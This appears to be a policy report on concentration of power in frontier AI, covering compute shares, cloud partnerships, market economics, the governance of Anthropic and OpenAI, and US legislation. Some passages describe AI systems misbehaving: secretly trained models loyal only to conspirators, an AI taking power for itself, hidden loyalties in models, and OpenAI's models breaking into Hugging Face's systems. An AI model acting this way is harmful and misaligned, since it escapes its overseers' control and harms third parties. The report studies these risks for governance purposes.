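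Since the end of 2025, compute has been moving towards the two largest independent developers. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal transferred the use of a large part of one frontier developer's compute to another, but left the ownership figures unchanged.

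On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 30 percent of the world's new compute in 2026 and 40 to 50 percent in 2027. New chips do far more work per unit of electricity than old ones, so a company that gets half of the new capacity soon has a large share of the total. Patel expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028 if the trend continues.

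In May, Epoch's researchers worked through a case in which two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and their stock grows a third faster than the world total. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 percent within five.

Neither calculation shows that this will happen. Patel notes that the two companies would probably have to pay at least $25 million per megawatt for compute that cost $10 million to $15 million in 2026, and that Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much. Safety measures could also slow the trend, because a company that withholds its best model earns less money to spend on chips. Epoch adds that total investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the chip supply may not keep growing fast enough for the leaders to keep quadrupling their compute. If either forecast is right, however, the finding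 that leading developers use less than half of the world's compute will be out of date within a few years.

### The deals between the companies

Where one company owns the chips and another uses them, control depends partly on the contract between them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) set out to record such relationships across the industry. They searched the web for news and announcements about 36 model developers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships described on those pages. After they removed duplicates and organisations that rarely appeared, 4,520 remained on the map. Of 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were correct on every point, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified because their sources were no longer available.

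Google had the most connections, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. TSMC comes first in a ranking of how far organisations act as suppliers, while US government agencies are near the bottom because they mostly buy.

Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for 80 percent of all ties. Yet the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is very low. Cen and colleagues report an HHI of 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 200 on the 10,000-point scale. On the same 10,000-point scale, it is 360 for ties involving models and 540 for ties involving chips and other computing hardware.

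The scores are so far below Akimitsu's because the study counts relationships, not the money involved. A contract for billions of dollars' worth of chips adds one tie in a given month, as does a small company's agreement to put a chatbot on its website. A company like TSMC can dominate an essential step with relatively few customers, so counting its deals misses most of its importance. Cen and colleagues expect weighting companies by revenue to show more concentration. The map also covers mainly English-language sources and is most complete around the large developers the search began with.

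Cen and colleagues' evidence about change over time is mixed, though they conclude that concentration is rising. The share of ties belonging to the top tenth of companies has grown since the end of 2023. But the reciprocal of their Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) has trended upward, which means that the HHI, a measure of concentration, has fallen.

The top tenth of firms can gain market share while the HHI falls if many small companies enter. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. The top tenth is one firm with 10 percent of the market, and the HHI is 1,000. Then 90 tiny firms enter and together take 10 percent. The top tenth is now the original ten firms, which hold 90 percent, but each firm's share has fallen from 10 percent to 9, and the HHI has dropped to about 811. The map therefore better fits an industry with several leaders and a growing number of small companies than one in which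 a single company is pulling ahead.

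## Why does control gather in a few firms, and what follows from it?

Frontier AI is expensive to develop and comparatively cheap to copy, and industries with costs like these tend to end up with few producers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training is a huge expense that the developer pays once, however many people use the model. Adapting it to a particular field costs much less, and the developer pays that once per field. Running the model costs a little for every request.

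### Costs that favour the largest developers

Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train, and answering a request costs one cent. A developer that answers 400 billion requests before the model is out of date spends one cent per request on training, or two cents in all. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the requests spends ten cents per request on training, or 11 cents in all. The larger developer can charge three cents and make a profit, while its rival would lose eight cents on every request at that price.

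The same model can plan a holiday, proofread a letter and check computer code, so a developer can spread its training costs over many industries. A company that trained a frontier model only for travel agents would have to recover the full cost from them.

Training is also getting more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, the computing for a frontier system would cost almost $4 billion in 2026.

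A market of a given size can support only so many frontier developers. Suppose customers pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year on training. The market can then support ten developers. If training costs triple each year and the market only doubles, it can support six a year later and four the year after. If the market also triples, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

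Money alone may not get a newcomer the chips it needs. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that the largest firms can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. That capacity lets them build better models, which attract customers whose money pays for more chips. Researchers strengthen this loop because they prefer to work where they can use the most computing power.

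AI itself may speed up the loop. Korinek and Vipra point out that a developer whose private models are better at programming can build its next model faster. If research does not get harder too quickly, the leader could pull further ahead with each model until nobody else can compete.

### Cloud companies as investors and suppliers

Most developers cannot pay for all this from sales, so they have turned to the companies that own the data centres. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about three such partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the publicly reported sums. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

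Much of this money goes back to the investor. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services, more than Google had invested in it. FTC staff call this "circular spending". The cloud company gets a share of the developer and a large customer, and it takes less risk than the size of the investment suggests. If the developer fails, the cloud company still has the data centres. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could rent them to others or use them itself.

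The investors also gained influence and information, though the terms varied between partnerships. Under at least one agreement, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one could see its partner's revenue weekly. This information is valuable because, as the FTC notes, all three cloud companies also build AI models that may compete with their partners'.

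In late 2023, some developers outside these partnerships reported waiting months to rent chips from the major cloud companies. One cloud company wrote that it was turning away start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but could not sign a long contract.

The documents show how a supplier could favour its partner, but not that any supplier broke the law or harmed competition. The FTC staff did not try to establish either. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, FTC commissioner Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the findings but advised readers to skip the chapter on possible consequences or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support the chapter's speculation. He also thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the big technology companies' dominance.

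Partnerships can also benefit customers. If a chip supplier and a model developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both, but a combined company may add only one. Developers can also outgrow their partners. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI later began renting computing power from Microsoft's competitors too.

### Forces that pull the other way

An early lead in AI has already disappeared once. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard.

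The leaderboard asks users which of two models gave the better answer, then converts their choices into scores. If one model scores Δ points more than another, the chance that a user prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so users would prefer it only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut its price per unit of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra report that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

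As a given ability becomes cheaper to produce, newcomers can match last year's best model for less than its developer spent. They may not have to train a model at all, because Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models, and the best open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months. A leading developer can therefore charge a high price only for what its model does better than open-weight models.

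Some companies have a reason to give models away. Meta earns its money from advertising, so releasing Llama cost it little revenue and attracted developers who might otherwise have ignored it as a latecomer.

Customers are also freer to leave than customers of earlier digital platforms were. A ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT, whereas someone who quits a social network loses touch with the friends who stay. Developers can learn from their users' conversations, but Korinek and Vipra note that this is not the main source of improvement. If each additional conversation improves a model less than the one before, smaller rivals can catch up. Habit still keeps many people with one chatbot, and a business that has built its software and trained its staff around one provider may find it expensive to switch.

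Heavy losses among the leaders are harder to interpret. A company that charges little more than its running costs cannot recover what it spent on training, so losses suggest that no company yet has a monopolist's power over prices. But the early digital platforms also lost money for years before most competitors gave up and the few survivors raised their profits.

Some AI companies have already given up their independence. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff at the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. A developer with a wealthy backer can survive losses that would ruin others, and OpenAI had such a backer in Microsoft.

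The following observations would help to show which forces are winning.

| What to watch | Sign of growing concentration | Sign of lasting competition |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Leaders raise them and keep their customers | They keep falling along with running costs |
| Lead over open-weight models | It grows | It stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Training costs | They grow faster than sales | Sales keep pace |
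| New developers | They sell up or rent their chips to the leaders | They reach the frontier and stay there |
| Research | One developer's lead grows with each model | The lead keeps changing hands |

The evidence so far on whether control is concentrating is mixed. Closed models' lead over open-weight models held steady in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic took a growing share of new chips. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three of the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, which shows that a rich newcomer could still catch up in 2024. But in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, giving Anthropic the use of more chips.

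Competition therefore looks strong in supplying AI abilities that have existed for several months, and weaker in creating new ones. A business that wants cheap translation will probably have many suppliers, but far fewer companies will decide when the next dangerous ability appears.

### Prices, dependence and political influence

Because prices are falling, customers have more reason to worry about dependence than about overcharging. Marciniak argues that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights, and that large firms can provide reliable services and make advanced tools widely available. The danger is greatest when people need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to challenge those decisions.

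If a hospital group lets a model schedule its operations and the provider then changes its terms or withdraws the model, the group might have to accept whatever it is offered. Buying from a second developer might not help, because both models could run in the same company's data centres.

Another complaint is that profit determines what gets built. A developer with limited chips has more reason to improve an office assistant for large companies than a tool for a language with few speakers. Universities could work on neglected problems, but Marciniak warns that those relying on free computing from cloud companies may choose topics that suit their sponsors. Universities may also lack the chips to check the companies' claims about their own models. Still, profit gives companies a reason to make things people want, and a public funder could neglect the same minorities.

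The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the main question is whether society should accept these companies' power, however useful their chatbots may be. Many people encounter AI mostly as something that employers and public agencies use on them without their choice. Like some other critics, the institute suspected that promises of superhuman AI mainly serve the industry. If those promises came true, though, the companies would have even more power.

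Companies can gain political influence without bribing or deceiving anyone, because a government may weaken a rule for fear that a company will build elsewhere or keep its product out of the country. Korinek and Vipra see this risk for the European Union, which has no leading developer and received some early Google and Anthropic models late. Large data-centre owners have similar leverage over local authorities, because their plans can affect a region's whole electricity network. Marciniak reports that in parts of London, where data centres compete for grid connections, limited capacity has delayed new housing.

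### Power that needs nobody's cooperation

Anyone who wants to seize control of a country has always needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A few people inside a company might secretly train a model to serve them and wait until the armed forces depended on it. They might also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computer networks and influence the public.

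A perfectly corrigible system would be no protection here, because it would obey the conspirators too. Protection would depend on who may give it instructions and whether anyone else can check.

The main objection is that the conspirators would need AI systems they could trust completely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power could not easily rely on other people to control the AI at the same time. If the AI's goals differed from the conspirators' goals, it could take power for itself. That risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it would make a reckless attempt more dangerous for everyone.

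The plot would also require a large advantage over everybody else. If rival companies and governments had similar models, they might detect the plot or defend themselves. A lead of four months might be too short for a takeover, especially since armies usually take years to adopt new equipment. But a short lead would offer less protection if the conspirators' systems were already in place.

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need employees and customers. This gives ordinary people influence even between elections. If AI did most of the work, a government could get its revenue from a few AI companies and would have less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated or content.

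Competition would bring this about, rather than any single decision. A company that replaced its staff with cheaper AI would grow faster than one that did not, and could spend some of the gains lobbying for laws that favoured automation. Countries that automated their economies and armies would put pressure on the rest to do the same. The owners of AI companies might eventually lose influence too, because those who insisted on making decisions themselves would lose business to those who let AI decide. Breaking up the largest companies would not solve this, and fiercer competition could make it worse.

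*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. A long pause would give societies time to adapt. Citizens could also vote to protect their position while they still had economic influence. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, which shows that a government with income from other sources need not neglect its people. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work.

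### How experts rank the danger

Researchers have turned to expert judgement because there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of such outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

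The experts considered 24 risks and estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took additional precautions, then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

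Without additional precautions, the centralisation of power came fourth.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The difference of 0.02 between first and fourth place is too small to matter, given the much larger uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of a catastrophe from centralised power is 12.1 to 24.8 percent. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included centralised power, making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks.

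The results are better evidence that specialists take the danger seriously than that its probability is 18 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The category also combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who expected greater inequality could have given the same answer as one who feared a dictatorship.

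Competitive races and centralised power both rank near the top, but a remedy for one may worsen the other. Having more developers, for example, would spread power more widely but could also give each a stronger reason to rush. The experts thought precautions would reduce the danger from races by about ten percentage points and the danger from centralised power by about seven. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to profit from it, which reinforces their advantage.

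### Whether a few developers are easier to supervise

Some concentration may be useful if it makes AI easier to control. Inspectors can visit five companies more often than 500, and a rich company can afford better security and more safety research. A safeguard built into one widely used model protects people in every business that uses it. The experts in the Delphi study gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the greatest responsibility for reducing risks, partly because action at the source prevents harm that users could not prevent. Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, society may have to give up some competition for safety.

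But having few developers does not guarantee that they will be careful or well supervised. Two companies can race as hard as ten if each fears that the other will win. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could fail together. A regulator that relied on the companies for its experts, computing power and test results would have trouble challenging them. AI Now's concern about power therefore bears on safety, because a government that considers a company too important to offend may also be unwilling to stop it.

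Electricity regulation offers a partial precedent. US law allows a single company to supply an area but forbids it to charge similar customers unreasonably different prices. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could similarly require AI companies to serve customers without discrimination. Such a rule would protect a small business from exclusion, but it would not reveal whether a model had a hidden loyalty to the people who trained it. Inspectors would need access to the model and its training to find that out, and enough independence to report what they found.

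## Do the companies' own structures and promises bind them to the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a legal purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Whether that purpose binds them depends on who can dismiss or sue the people in charge and who can rewrite the rules.

### Shares, votes and directors

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in an ordinary American company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Many companies also pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic concludes that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. People whom the company harms have no vote unless they own shares.

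A share usually carries one vote, but a company can create classes of shares with more votes or none, which lets founders control a company they mostly do not own. Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has shares with ten votes, one vote and no vote. According to Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), Google's founders held 51.5 percent of the votes at the end of 2023. They owned 86.5 percent of the ten-vote shares, which made up 6.99 percent of all shares, so about 6 percent of the company's shares gave them control. Of all the shares, roughly 47 percent carried one vote each and 46 percent carried none.

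Such arrangements are now common. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Alphabet is otherwise a conventional listed company. No charity or trust chooses its directors, and they have no stated public purpose to weigh against profit. The directors could still delay a dangerous model, because courts give them wide freedom to decide what serves shareholders in the long run. But nobody is responsible for making them do so, and the founders could vote out a board that disagreed with them.

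### What "public benefit" requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

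The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. If a new model might help someone build a weapon, the board could delay it at a cost of billions of dollars, or release it because the profits would pay for safety research. Delaware law, which governs both companies, allows either decision if the directors are well informed, have no personal stake in the outcome, and reach a conclusion that some person of sound judgement could approve.

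Members of the public cannot sue over the balance. Delaware allows such lawsuits only from shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the company's initial value at $1.5 trillion, so a 2 percent stake would have cost $30 billion. At the offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which a campaign group could plausibly afford. The group would still have to convince a court that no sensible board would have made the same decision.

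Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees now choose their successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board, and they can renew their one-year terms without limit.

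In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was among the first trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

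Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gave its seven co-founders control of nearly everything the trust does not decide. The company now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
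| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects. Before the offering, a separate class of investors elected one of the three (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but neither has a vote in these elections.

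The founders' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the votes. Each held about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a fund for public benefit, and since those were about 5 percent of the company, the seven founders together owned roughly a tenth. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree how to cast the Class F vote, it is split the same way as the Class A votes. The founders' share of the votes lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

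The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. In early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors it had chosen and three it had not. One of the latter, chief executive Dario Amodei, could break a tie, loops notes. The trust could therefore lose a vote until it filled the seat.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic included this "failsafe" because it regarded the trust as an experiment that might go wrong. On Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it is an independent check on the founders only while employees do not side with them against it.

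### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights that no other shareholder has. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the reorganisation, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also dismiss them.

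The Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. At the reorganisation, all of them also sat on the board of the business except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano joined on those terms in September 2026. But the OpenAI Foundation announced that two directors who had joined in July, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY, sit on both boards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, as saying that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

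An agreement with California's attorney general gives OpenAI's safety committee an unusually clear power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

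OpenAI had not sold shares to the public when Anthropic did. An offering would bring in more owners who want a return, but the Foundation would keep its right to choose the directors unless OpenAI changed its charter.

### The attempt to dismiss Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to leave with him. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

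An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the crisis did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It did show a limit on every structure of this kind, which is that a board with full legal authority still cannot run an AI company without its researchers. In this case, a wealthy partner was ready to hire them.

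A similar dispute at Anthropic might go differently, because its employees would not have to threaten to resign. If Mowshowitz is right about the rules, they could vote with the founders to weaken the trust. Whether that makes a dangerous decision more likely depends on the staff. Fear of losing researchers may also have encouraged OpenAI to pause some of its training in August 2026.

OpenAI's reorganisation two years after the crisis was a better test of what outsiders can achieve. The company first proposed a structure that would have left the charity mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its plans for nearly a year, and Aprill thinks the final settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals. The attorneys general had this influence because they supervise charities on the public's behalf.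 They would have had much less over a company with no charity in its structure.

The settlement did not preserve OpenAI's main promise about money, which was to cap investors' profits and give anything above the cap to the charity. All shareholders now gain in proportion to their shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half the company. OpenAI valued the charity's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, so half the company would have been worth about $250 billion. OpenAI points out that the charity will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

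### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to pause if the safeguards that more capable models need were not ready, whatever its rivals did. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes those safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

The argument for dropping these commitments is that a company that stops alone falls behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, giving every company a reason to loosen them further. But the same argument would justify dropping any promise to pause alone, because such promises are meant for competition and matter only when rivals carry on.

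No part of Anthropic's structure prevented the change. By Zinner's account, the trust has held its rights to elect four directors since that same month. The duty to balance profit and public benefit did not prevent it either, because directors could reasonably believe that humanity would be better off with Anthropic at the frontier. The company can still stop voluntarily, and in November it delayed training its next model, but if it carries on, it no longer has a broken promise to explain.

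The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public protest the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

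More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl; Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, so the list is better evidence of distrust than of support for any one remedy.

In response to general criticism of Anthropic's safety culture, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company remains true to its vision and wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In September, after a researcher resigned in protest, the company had said its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

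These replies and the main charge can both be true, since a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still be building something it considers extremely dangerous. Mowshowitz, who already held this view, takes the share filing to mean that AI which helps build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Whether that is reckless depends on whether a cautious company at the frontier makes the others safer or only adds another competitor, and no company charter can settle that question.

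### The case for protecting directors from shareholders

Anthropic defends its structure with the economic argument that the larger a company's effects on people who have no contract with it, the worse it is for its directors to answer only to shareholders. A customer or supplier can bargain with a company, but someone who dies in an epidemic that an AI model helped to cause never had a contract with the developer.

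In a company with widely spread ownership, an investment fund could campaign to replace directors who chose a costly delay mainly to protect other people. At Anthropic, such a campaign would fail even if every public investor joined it. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and investors who disliked the delay could do little except sell their shares.

This is an advantage, but the same protection would cover directors who chose to rush. A company can also have some of this protection without a public purpose, since Alphabet's founders could use their 51.5 percent of the votes to defend a costly delay. Anthropic adds a board majority chosen by people with no money at stake.

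Anthropic faces financial pressure from its suppliers as well as its shareholders. Zinner reports that its contracts, nearly all for computing power, commit it to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The company has enough cash to survive a short pause, particularly after raising more than $100 billion in November. A long pause that cut into sales would be much harder, because the suppliers could sue for payment even if the trust agreed with the reason for the pause.

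### What outsiders can enforce

The commitments differ a good deal in who can enforce or change them.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee may halt a release | California's attorney general | OpenAI, with the attorney general's agreement |
| Directors must balance profit and public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and shareholders together |
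| Anthropic's trust elects four directors | The trust | The trust with the board or shareholders, or a large majority of shareholders alone |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No outsider directly | Anthropic |

Even the first of these guarantees only that the committee has the power to halt a model. The members decide whether to use that power, just as Anthropic's directors decide how to balance public benefit against profit. An attorney general or a judge could intervene if they broke the rules, but not simply because they were too optimistic about a model.

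Outsiders have some indirect ways to hold companies to their published policies. Investors can sue a listed company that misled them about its safety practices. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, although developers write their own frameworks and can revise them if they publish their reasons.

Without a legal right, people have to rely on persuasion. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision, and the reversal was also Anthropic's decision.

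## Can governments steer or halt frontier AI?

A government can force a company to do what it would otherwise only promise to do. The United States did this once, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models. But by early December 2026, Congress had passed no law specifically for stopping dangerous AI models, though several bills would have created one.

### Five kinds of legal tool

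Laws on frontier AI can require information, set conditions before release, order a stop, assign liability for harm, or change the structure of the market.

| Tool | Who triggers it | What somebody has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The law itself, once a developer is large enough | That the developer failed to publish or report |
| Conditions before release | The developer, by seeking approval | That the model meets the standard |
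| Stop order | A minister or senior official | That the model is dangerous, often imminently so |
| Liability | An injured person or an attorney general | Harm, and the developer's responsibility for it |
| Market structure | Usually a competition authority | That a merger, contract or other conduct harms competition |

Disclosure laws have been the easiest to pass. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The attorney general can seek penalties without proving that any model was dangerous. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing such frameworks.

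In Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Tracking would not slow AI development by itself, but an official can hardly justify a stop order without knowing what a laboratory is doing.

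Liability applies after harm has occurred, and it deters developers who fear having to pay. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when even the developer cannot explain why its model acted as it did. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies an explicit duty of care, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House, would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would cover victims such as Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July.

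In the earlier example, a shutdown makes financial sense for the owner once the accident risk reaches 10 percent. Full liability would lower that threshold to 1 percent. The incentive to shut down weakens when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, a million deaths would cost $13 trillion, nearly nine times Anthropic's value when it went public.

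### The shutdown duty in SB 1047 and after

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers to put a "full shutdown" capability in place before training any model that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network.

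SB 1047 did not settle how to weigh the disruption of a shutdown against the danger of leaving a model running. The developer would at least have had to consider the disruption before an emergency. If a hospital group used the model to schedule its operations, for example, the developer might have planned to give warning, or to keep a limited version running while staff took over. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it left the decision to do so mainly to them.

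Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might make the public feel safer than it was. SB 53, which he signed a year later, and New York's RAISE Act both require safety plans and incident reports, but neither includes a shutdown requirement.

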